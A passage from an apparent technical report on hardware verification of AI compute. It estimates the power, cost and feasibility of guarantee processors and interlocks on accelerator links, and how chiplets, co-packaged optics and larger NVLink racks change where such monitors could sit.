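| Link | Relay power per GPU | Looks feasible at line rate | Looks doubtful or impractical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network | 16 W, or almost none inside a NIC | Relaying, bandwidth caps, address checks, encryption | Interpreting every gradient |
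| PCIe | 10 W | Relaying, encryption, checks on new kernels and launch commands | A slow decision on every launch |
| NVLink-C2C | 36 W | Encryption on the chips with the processor's keys | A separate relay that inspects every memory access |
| NVLink | 120 W | Encryption on the GPUs with the processor's keys, counting bytes, sampling | A separate relay that interprets or holds every message |
| HBM | 768 W | Occasional reads by DMA | Any external device that handles all the traffic |

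The scale-out network is the easiest place to start. NICs already encrypt 800 Gb/s in dedicated hardware, and large gradient exchanges can often overlap with computation. PCIe is also feasible, because retimers already relay its traffic at full speed and the slowest checks apply only to new kernel code.

A guarantee processor is harder to add to NVLink-C2C than you would expect from the link's bandwidth alone, because a program that reads the other chip's memory may have to wait for each small read before it can continue. None of the benchmarks above tested this link. On NVLink, a separate relay would add about a tenth of a B200's power consumption to every Rubin GPU, and it would delay exchanges whose latency software can't easily hide. Using the encryption engines already in the GPU would avoid the need for a relay, but the verifier would then have to trust NVIDIA's circuits.

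The 768-watt figure for HBM is based on an external link, which nobody would use for memory. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* estimates that a connection between neighbouring dies uses about 0.5 pJ per bit, or 77 watts at Rubin's full memory bandwidth. An interlock on that connection would have to be built into the package from the start, and it would delay the compute dies' constant memory reads.

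## Cost per accelerator

Nobody has published a bill of materials (a list of parts and their prices) for a guarantee processor on an accelerator's links. Petrie and Aarne give no unit prices. The researchers behind *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* expect the parts of a demonstration gateway to cost less than the few months of engineers' time needed to build it, but they don't price the parts either. An estimate therefore has to start from a formula:

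cost per accelerator = *D*/*N* + *H* + *E* + *W* + *L*

*D* is the cost of designing the processor and *N* is the number of units made. *H* is the cost of the chip, its board and assembly, *E* is the accelerator's share of the enclosure cost, and *W* is the cost of the electricity the processor uses over its lifetime. *L* is the value of lost performance. If the processor slows an accelerator of price *P* by a fraction *s*, then *L* is about *s* × *P*, because the owner has paid for work that the accelerator no longer does.

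One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that the hardware should not significantly raise the total cost of a data centre. Their rough guess is that a significant increase would be 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require the processor, and 20% if it has high-level support. For a $40,000 accelerator considered alone, that is $400–800, $2,000 and $8,000. These amounts are guesses about what developers would tolerate, not estimates of the processor's cost.

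### The development budget

The outside effort that Petrie and Aarne propose, at $10 million to $100 million, would produce a working version for leading accelerators, with a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the NIC and automatic checks of declared work. Their estimates for the separate projects are:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Review of existing NICs and design of the processor | 12–44 |
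| Language and tools for declaring work | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 4 for basic rules, 14 or more with sophisticated ones |

The total is 42 to 92 person-years, or somewhat more, excluding integration. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to $13–28 million. The rest of a $100 million budget could pay for integration, test chips and attempts to break the system. The budget does not cover making the devices in quantity.

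### FPGA, custom chip or modified NIC

A relay needs one set of connections facing the accelerator and another facing the rest of the system, so a relay on a 16-lane PCIe link needs 32 lanes. Rubin's NIC traffic runs at 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, so a relay for it needs transceivers (circuits that send and receive the signals) for 3.2 Tb/s each way. Under NVIDIA's reduced specification, Rubin's NVLink runs at 12 Tb/s in each direction, so a relay there needs transceivers for 24 Tb/s each way. The original specification, 3.6 TB/s for both directions together, would have required 28.8 Tb/s each way.

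FPGAs have the clearest prices. AMD lists an evaluation kit with its VP1802, a large networking FPGA, at $17,995, and the distributor DigiKey charges $20,363 for the kit (*Versal Premium Adaptive SoC VPK180*). Kit prices are only a rough guide because they include a development board and a large buyer would negotiate.

iWave's *Versal™ Premium VP1802 System on module* lists 140 transceivers at up to 112 Gb/s each for this chip, or 15.7 Tb/s in total each way. That is ample for the NIC link. It would also just cover a relay for Blackwell's NVLink, which needs 14.4 Tb/s, but Rubin would need two chips per GPU. The largest chip in the same series would not be enough either, since Xilinx's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) gives a maximum of 17.6 Tb/s.

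The FPGA also needs transceivers fast enough for each lane, as well as enough total bandwidth. If each NVLink lane runs at 200 Gb/s, 112 Gb/s transceivers can't connect to it, however many the FPGA has. The evaluation board brings only a little over 4 Tb/s out to its connectors, so a relay for NVLink would need a new board as well.

Although PCIe has modest bandwidth, the iWave module has slightly too few connections for a full relay, which needs 32. It has 28 to 30, made up of 16 for PCIe and 12 to 14 others that are fast enough for fifth-generation PCIe. Rubin uses the sixth generation, for which AMD has a newer FPGA series.

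Encryption further narrows the choice of chips. AMD sells a smaller kit for $11,994, whose FPGA has 600 Gb/s Ethernet circuits and 400 Gb/s encryption engines. A mid-range chip described in CNX Software's *AMD Versal Prime VM2152 mid-range adaptive SoC features 112 Gbps GTM Transceivers* (2026) has one 400 Gb/s engine, half of what an 800 Gb/s NIC needs. For its larger FPGAs, AMD describes a design with built-in encryption that carries 4.8 Tb/s, counting both directions. A Rubin GPU's NIC traffic is 3.2 Tb/s counted the same way.

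A custom chip could have as many transceivers as its designers chose to pay for, and one chip can serve many GPUs at once, as NVIDIA's NVLink switches do. A custom guarantee processor has no published price. Intel, which sells both custom chips and FPGAs, says custom chips have the lowest manufacturing cost per unit and the highest up-front engineering cost, while FPGAs generally need no such up-front spending. AnySilicon, a trade site, gives a rule of thumb that FPGAs are usually the better choice below about 10,000 units a year.

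If a custom unit costs $500 to make and an FPGA board costs $2,000 in volume, a $50 million custom design would pay for itself after about 33,000 units. If the board instead cost as much as AMD's smaller kit, the break-even point would be about 4,400 units. Including the cost of designing the FPGA's configuration would lower both numbers. A single cluster can have 100,000 accelerators, so FPGAs make sense mainly for prototypes and early deployments, unless a verifier values their protection against sabotage at the factory enough to pay the difference.

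A modified NIC has no published price either. *H* includes only its extra cost over a standard NIC, because the operator has to buy NICs anyway. This extra cost could be small if a NIC maker adds a guarantee processor to a chip it already sells in large numbers. It could be much larger for cloud companies that would have to replace their own network hardware.

| Build | Published price | PCIe | NIC link | Rubin's NVLink |
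|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | $11,994–20,363 for a kit | Nearly enough lanes for the fifth generation; the sixth needs a newer FPGA | Enough on a large FPGA | At least two large FPGAs per GPU, and possibly too slow per lane |
| Custom chip | None | Enough, if designed for it | Enough, if designed for it | Possible, with NVIDIA's cooperation |
| Modified NIC | None | Connects to PCIe but does not relay traffic between CPU and GPU | Enough | No connection |

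Optical switches provide a rough cost comparison for hardware on the scale-up links. *ACOS* (2026), a proposal for joining GPUs through many cheap optical switches, estimates that a 72-GPU rack that can tolerate failures needs about $2,135 of switches per GPU. These switches only redirect light, so a relay that also has to recover, check and resend the data would probably cost at least as much.

### A worked example

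Suppose, for illustration, that the processor costs $50 million to design and slows a $40,000 accelerator by 3%. The design costs $500 per unit over 100,000 units and $10 per unit over 5 million. The slowdown costs $1,200 per accelerator in both cases.

| Units made | Slowdown | Accelerator price | Design per unit | Lost performance | Both, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | $40,000 | $5,000 | $1,200 | 15.5% |
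| 100,000 | 3% | $40,000 | $500 | $1,200 | 4.3% |
| 5 million | 3% | $40,000 | $10 | $1,200 | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | $40,000 | $500 | $200 | 1.8% |
| 5 million | 0.5% | $40,000 | $10 | $200 | 0.5% |
| 5 million | 14% | $40,000 | $10 | $5,600 | 14.0% |
| 100,000 | 3% | $75,000 | $500 | $2,250 | 3.7% |

A processor that causes a 3% slowdown exceeds the 1–2% tolerance even if the hardware is free. The 5% tolerance allows $2,000 for a $40,000 accelerator. After the cost of the slowdown and each unit's share of the design cost, $790 remains for the chip, enclosure and electricity if the makers produce 5 million units, but only $300 if they produce 100,000. Reducing the slowdown from 3% to 2% would save $400, compared with $100 from halving the price of a $200 chip.

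Volume affects the cost per unit most when few units are made. One country's pilot project might need 10,000 units, and the design cost per unit alone would then exceed the 5% tolerance. An international agreement would need far more units. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 5 million units would cover about a quarter of them. Making more than 5 million would barely reduce the design cost per unit any further.

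The slowdown is the least certain input. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the slowdown from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question, not addressed in the published literature. The table's 14% is close to the loss that independent tests of NVIDIA's confidential computing found for short answers on eight B200s, while adapted software on a single B200 usually lost less than 1%. An owner with spare capacity also loses less than the formula suggests, because they would not have used all of the lost capacity.

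The $40,000 price is probably too low a basis for the cost of a slowdown, because a slower accelerator also wastes the equipment around it. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per GPU with networking and other components. Buildings and power supply add to this. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35–60 billion to build, including $12–20 billion for compute hardware. If a $40,000 accelerator makes up between a third and two-fifths of the site's cost per accelerator, that cost is $100,000–120,000, and a 3% slowdown costs $3,000–3,600.

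A 3% slowdown wastes 3% of either the accelerator's price or the whole site's cost, but a $500 chip is 1.3% of the accelerator's price and only about 0.5% of the site's cost per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's goal concerns the whole data centre, so the chip's price matters even less than its share of the accelerator's price suggests. At the 1-gigawatt site, each percentage point of slowdown wastes $350–600 million of construction spending. Using the entire $100 million development budget to remove one point would pay for itself at a single site.

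### Electricity and the power supply

*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) calculates the electricity cost of a server with eight small FPGA cards. Including cooling, the server uses 18 megawatt-hours a year, which costs €2,300, or about €0.13 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, and with the same allowance for cooling, each watt costs about €7 over five years. Electricity for the 10-watt PCIe relay from the earlier power estimates would therefore cost about €70 over that period, compared with €115 for the 16-watt relay for NIC traffic and €870 for the 120-watt NVLink relay. An interlock inside a NIC would add very little to the electricity cost.

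Those watts also take up capacity that could have powered accelerators. Apart from the compute hardware, the 1-gigawatt site costs $23–40 billion, or $23–40 per watt. If that whole cost scaled with power, an NVLink relay would use $2,800–4,800 worth of the site, several times the relay's electricity bill. The true amount is probably lower, because some construction costs do not depend on power, but it is still another reason against a separate relay on NVLink.

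### Costs that are easy to miss

Redundant guarantee processors add to the cost per accelerator. With three processors that vote, the owner has to buy three chips. If three makers also design them independently, a design cost of $50 million becomes $150 million, which is $1,500 per accelerator when spread over 100,000 accelerators and $30 when spread over 5 million.

Sealed racks may also need spare accelerators, which are far more expensive. Two spares for every 72 accelerators add about $1,110 to the cost of each working one, and two may not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* derives a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's Llama 3 training run. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have about 63 failures in five years. Even if only one in ten required a replacement accelerator, the rack would use six spares,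 at a cost of about $3,300 per working accelerator. That is more than 8% of an accelerator's price, so letting technicians open the rack under supervision would probably be cheaper.

A failed guarantee processor can also stop a working accelerator. If each processor fails once in ten years and a repair takes two days, the accelerator loses about 0.05% of its time, worth $22. The loss is much larger in a synchronized training run. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators would stop 4.4 times a day, as calculated earlier. If it lost ten minutes per stop, it would lose 3% of its time, as much as from the slowdown in the worked example. Fast recovery is therefore worth paying for even if each processor rarely fails.

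The processor also needs storage for its logs. Three months of uncompressed training records would take about 7 TB, at the 2.3 TB a month calculated earlier. At about €18 per terabyte, the rate implied by the gateway's storage estimate, this would cost about €125 for each accelerator. Solid-state memory inside a sealed device would cost more.

Certification, like design, is a fixed cost. Petrie and Aarne suggest a process similar to FIPS 140 but do not estimate its price. If it cost $5 million, it would add $50 per accelerator when spread over 100,000 units and $1 when spread over 5 million. A significant change to the chip or enclosure could require recertification. Installation also adds to the cost. Baker and colleagues note that precise verification may need one sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean millions of installations.

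Several of these costs recur with new generations of accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The links may change before a design is finished, as PCIe did between Hopper and Blackwell. An FPGA's owner can reprogram its logic but can't give it faster transceivers. *N* in the formula is therefore the number of units made before the next redesign, not the total over the life of an agreement. If a $50 million design serves three generations of 100,000 units each, it costs $167 per unit, but three separate designs at that price would cost $500 per unit. Designers could keep most of the saving by reusing the guarantee processor and replacing only the circuits that connect it to the link.

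## Chiplets, larger systems and co-packaged optics

A designer who keeps up with faster links still needs somewhere to put the interlock. Manufacturers have been closing off the available places to save power and gain speed, and some people might conclude that external interlocks will soon be impossible. The argument has four premises:

1. An external device can only go where someone can open a connection without rebuilding a package, such as at a cable, a slot or a replaceable module.
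2. The links that carry most of an accelerator's traffic are moving into packages or onto fixed circuit boards.
3. Links that cover longer distances are changing from electrical signals to light right beside the chip, which leaves no electrical output for a relay to use.
4. No new openings appear in their place.

If all four premises hold, an external guarantee processor has to move to the edge of the rack or the building, where it receives less evidence. Current hardware mostly supports the premise about packages and boards, but optics have so far replaced electrical outputs only on network switches. At least one new system also has an opening that older ones lacked.

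### Chiplets and short links

Manufacturers increasingly assemble chiplets in one package instead of making a single large chip. The chiplets often sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. NVIDIA counts 12 chips in each Rubin package, including the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have four compute dies and 1 TB of memory, and that its successor Feynman, due in 2028, will stack dies. Traffic that once crossed NVLink between separate GPUs will then stay inside one package. With 1 TB, a package could hold a model of about 62 billion parameters during training, compared with 18 billion for Rubin. A relay or tap on the connections inside a package would have to be a die, and the manufacturer would have to include it before sealing the package.

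UCIe, an open standard first published in 2022, specifies how dies from different companies can connect. It would make it easier to attach a guarantee chiplet from another company, but the accelerator's manufacturer still decides which dies go into the package.

The connection between CPU and accelerator has changed in a similar way. In an ordinary server, the accelerator can be a card in a PCIe slot, and a relay could in principle fit between the card and the slot. NVLink-C2C, which is already in production, joins a Vera CPU to two Rubin GPUs over a short connection with no slot. It also carries cache-coherence messages, which a relay would have to pass on without disrupting their timing. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme, announced in 2025, lets other companies design CPUs and accelerators that use its links. This could spread connections without slots to more makes of chip, but it also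 gives NVIDIA a way to let another company build a guarantee processor for NVLink.

In the NVL72, NVLink still runs through a removable part, a cartridge of copper cables that connects the GPU trays to the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, replaces the cartridge with a fixed circuit board called a midplane, according to ServeTheHome. Tom's Hardware reports that a cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables, and that the board's electrical impedance has to stay within 5% of its target. It would be hard to add a relay to such a board after it is made. But Kyber has been delayed to 2028, so the cartridge will stay in use for some time.

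### An opening in NVIDIA's inference racks

NVIDIA now also sells racks of LPUs, inference chips licensed from Groq that keep their data in fast on-chip memory. In *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe the layout they expect in the production version. In that layout, each LPU has one 100 Gb/s lane to an FPGA and no PCIe connection of its own. The FPGA serves eight LPUs and translates their traffic into PCIe for the CPU and into Ethernet for the scale-out network.

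A programmable device therefore already sits on the path between the host and the accelerator, where an interlock would go. The LPU's calculations are also deterministic, so a guarantee processor that recomputed samples should not have to tolerate random differences. However, each LPU also has 90 lanes to other LPUs in the rack, and none of that traffic crosses an FPGA. This arrangement may also be temporary, because a later version, the LP40, will connect over NVLink, which could make some of the FPGAs' translation unnecessary.

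### What co-packaged optics change

Most connections between racks use optical fibre. Usually, an electrical signal crosses the switch's circuit board to a pluggable module at the front, which converts it to light. Co-packaged optics put the converter in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance, which saves power. NVIDIA claims up to five times better optical power efficiency than with pluggable modules.

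Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that operators give up a good deal in exchange for the benefits of co-packaged optics. They can replace a pluggable module without switching off the equipment, and they can upgrade it separately from the chip. A co-packaged converter is fixed to the package, so a fault in it may require replacing the whole package or board. Co-packaging also removes a convenient place for a guarantee processor, which could have been built into a replacement module.

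Co-packaged optics still send light through a fibre outside the package, where a splitter can copy it to a tap, although this weakens the signal for the intended recipient. An operator could also cut the fibre and insert a relay that turns the light into electrical signals, checks them and turns them back into light. Co-packaging makes such a relay more expensive, because it would need matching optics and a lot of power, but nobody would have to open the accelerator's package to install it.

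Future optics could make this harder. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer* reports that NVIDIA has built research prototypes with the converter on the silicon interposer, much closer to the processor. A related demonstration sends eight wavelengths through one fibre path at up to 32 Gb/s each, or 256 Gb/s in total. Rubin's NVLink would need about 47 such paths in each direction, and a relay would have to separate the wavelengths in each path. NVIDIA's researchers describe this as work on possible future products.

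Optics in network switches are much further along. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with NVIDIA's co-packaged optics switches. The companies call it the first large deployment to run production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The switches connect NVL72 racks to one another and don't replace the copper NVLink connections inside each rack.

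Vendors are also still developing pluggable modules. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Cisco announced plans for a new format with 400 Gb/s lanes, for both switches and NICs. Cisco lists ease of servicing among the format's advantages in the announcement, published by Investing News Network as *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor*. An operator could therefore keep a replaceable part at the NIC's end of a link, even if the switch at the other end has none.

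| Technology | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an external relay or tap |
|---|---|---|
| Several compute dies in one package | In production with two dies; four due in 2027 | No access once the package is sealed |
| NVLink-C2C | In production | No slot between CPU and GPU |
| Fixed board for NVLink | Delayed to 2028 | No cable cartridge to replace |
| Co-packaged optics in network switches | In production | No replaceable module at the switch, but the fibre remains |
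| Co-packaged optics in NVLink switches | Due in 2028, perhaps in small numbers earlier | Fibre between racks, probably copper inside them |
| Optics on the accelerator's interposer | Research prototypes | Only fibre leaves the package on those links |

### The boundary moves outward

If a guarantee processor cannot be placed on the links near the accelerator, the next practical place is the edge of the scale-up system, the group of GPUs joined by NVLink. For the H100, that group was usually a server with eight GPUs, and it is now a rack with 72. *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics* (Chen, 2026) reports that Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's head of networking, considers the whole data centre to be the computing unit now.

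An interlock at the edge of a rack would miss most of the traffic. By NVIDIA's current specifications, the links in a Vera Rubin rack total 216 TB/s for NVLink, 65 TB/s for NVLink-C2C and 32.4 TB/s for the scale-out network. The interlock would cover only the scale-out network, about a tenth of the combined bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, expects the bandwidth per rack to rise from about 130 TB/s with Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s with Feynman.

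NVIDIA has announced NVL576, a system that would join eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs each. Copper would carry NVLink inside each rack, and co-packaged optics (CPO) in the switches would carry it between racks. (NVIDIA had earlier used "576" for a single Kyber rack, apparently by counting each of the four dies in a package as a GPU.) In the Feynman generation, NVL1152 would join eight Kyber racks. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this system would be "all CPO", but its technical blog mentioned optics only between racks. Patel and colleagues think copper inside the racks is more likely.

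In NVL576, optical NVLink would cross the edge of every rack. The designer would have to put an interlock on those links too, or draw the boundary around all eight racks. That choice is not yet urgent, because Patel and colleagues expected NVL576 only in low volume for testing, and Tom's Hardware later reported that it might be delayed. NVIDIA also dropped a plan to link two racks with copper after its largest customers objected to running them as one unit. A design for the edge of a 72-GPU rack therefore has a fairly stable target until about 2028.

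### A trillion-parameter model in one rack

A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, so the rack could hold 20 copies if it stored nothing else. NVIDIA's product page uses such a model, Kimi K2.5, as an example workload. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter under the common recipe described earlier, or 16 TB. That leaves 4.7 TB for activations, so the whole training run could fit inside one rack.

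The table compares three system sizes. The times assume that the GPUs reach half their peak eight-bit speed. For NVL576, they also assume that a Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as a Rubin, because it has twice as many compute dies.

| System | HBM | Largest model in training | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 0.288 TB | 18 billion parameters | 362 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion | 5 years |
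| NVL576, not yet available | about 576 TB | 36 trillion | 115 days |

A monitor at the edge of the NVL72 would miss the kernels, the partial sums, the tokens sent to experts and all the gradients. It might not even receive a steady flow of training text, because the rack's CPUs can have up to 54 TB of their own memory, enough for about 25 trillion tokens at 17 bits each. The owner could load all the text first and then train for months with hardly any outside traffic. The monitor would record one large inbound transfer and, if the owner later exported the model, one large outbound transfer. In between, a power meter would show heavy use while the rack's network links carried almost no traffic, which should at least prompt questions.

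For now, a rack's limited speed protects the verifier more than its limited memory does. A rack can hold the model but would need years to train it at frontier scale, so a developer who wants to finish sooner has to combine many racks, and their gradients then cross the edge of the rack. Fine-tuning an existing trillion-parameter model takes far less computation, so a rule against fine-tuning would be much easier to break inside one rack. With NVL576, even a run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in about four months without using the scale-out network.

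The same trend affects the bandwidth-capped pods that Scher and Thiergart propose and rate as highly feasible within one to two years. A Vera Rubin rack has fewer GPUs than their pod of 128 H100s but can do about five times as many eight-bit operations a second. Pod limits should therefore cap total computing speed rather than the number of accelerators, and the verifier would have to revise them with each generation of hardware.

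### A guarantee chiplet

The most direct response to integration is to put the guarantee processor inside the package too. Petrie and Aarne prefer a self-contained block there to logic spread throughout the accelerator. Spread-out logic would be harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder to audit and to reuse in another make of chip.

In a package like Rubin's, the two small dies that carry traffic to the CPU and to other GPUs look like the best location. All external traffic already crosses them, so a block there would not need a second set of transceivers or the power to run them. It could also control the encryption keys directly. Petrie and Aarne don't discuss these particular dies, and NVIDIA hasn't announced such a block.

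The manufacturer would have to reserve space, power and wiring, route the links so that they can't work without the block, and give outsiders enough information to check that no other route exists. A separate chiplet would also need a connection that suits the package, whether UCIe or the manufacturer's own.

Each added die is another part that can fail during assembly. Yi and Wilkerson point out that a package's yield, the share of packages that work, is roughly the product of the yields of its parts. If one guarantee chiplet in 100 ruined its package, the manufacturer would lose 1% of its output. At the $40,000 price used earlier, that is $400 of lost sales per accelerator, probably more than the chiplet would cost. If the chiplet failed later, the operator might have to replace the whole package.

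A guarantee processor might also be placed in the memory. Feynman will use custom HBM, which Tom's Hardware expects to be a variant of the next memory standard. Custom HBM generally lets the buyer choose some of the logic at the bottom of the memory stack. A guarantee processor there could read weights without relying on the accelerator's replies, but both NVIDIA and the memory maker would have to cooperate.

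### A security block in the optics or NIC

A standard security block could instead go into the part that connects the accelerator to the network. If that part is a NIC, its maker would add the block to a chip that already encrypts traffic, and the accelerator's designer would have little to do unless the verifier also wanted DMA reads. If it is a co-packaged converter, the switch's manufacturer would have to build the block into a hot, crowded package alongside the switch chip. Yi and Wilkerson warn that, without shared standards for these converters, every product becomes a special case. A guarantee block would then need a new design for each product.

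The new pluggable format might be easier for outsiders to build for, because NVIDIA and Cisco are working with two connector companies on a range of hardware from several suppliers. A specialist could perhaps make a module with a guarantee block inside. The first modules are to have 16 lanes of 400 Gb/s, or 6.4 Tb/s in each direction, which is eight times what an 800 Gb/s NIC encrypts. The manufacturers would need to publish the electrical interface and allow enough power and cooling for the extra circuits.

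All these versions sit at the edge of the scale-up system, so they would miss everything a rack-edge interlock misses. If optics eventually carry NVLink out of the accelerator's package, a block in the converter could cover the scale-up traffic too, but no such accelerator is on sale.

### An enclosure around the rack

An enclosure around the whole rack requires the least from the chip designer. The accelerators, CPUs and NVLink connections stay as they are, and the interlocks go where cables leave the enclosure. The enclosure's maker can also work from a shared design, since the NVL72 follows NVIDIA's MGX rack standard, which NVIDIA calls an open architecture. Petrie and Aarne think that matching a standard size would speed up deployment. For liquid-cooled racks, they suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing the heat to a second loop at the wall, so that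 no coolant pipe has to go through the wall.

The manufacturer or operator would still have to bring all the network and management cables out through guarded openings, and arrange repairs that don't give the owner unsupervised access. Repairs would be a bigger problem with an enclosure around all eight racks of an NVL576, because its 576 accelerators would have an interruption about every three days at the failure rate of Meta's Llama training run.

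### How long integrated designs would take to matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in guarantee hardware would displace older accelerators 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins active work, and the same estimate applies to a guarantee chiplet. They allow one to four years for design changes. This range is rough because NVIDIA doesn't publish its schedules, but according to some of their sources, a major change takes three years.

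Older chips would lose their importance over the remaining 2.7 to 3.9 years if the stock of computing power kept growing at its recent pace of about 2.3-fold a year. If all the growth came from the new generation, older chips would make up 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, older chips would take 5.5 to 8 years to fall to the same shares, and the whole process would take 6.5 to 12 years.

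If NVIDIA began in January 2027, hardware with integrated guarantees would displace older hardware between about September 2030 and late 2034. If the change took three years, it would be too late for Feynman and would arrive with a later generation. A chiplet that required no changes to the compute dies might be ready sooner, but older accelerators would still take time to lose their importance.

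Even after newer accelerators displace them, the old chips could still serve or fine-tune models and run smaller training jobs. An owner who wanted to avoid the guarantee chiplet would have a good reason to keep them. A verifier would therefore need NIC interlocks and rack enclosures for the older chips well into the 2030s, even if every new accelerator had a guarantee processor inside.
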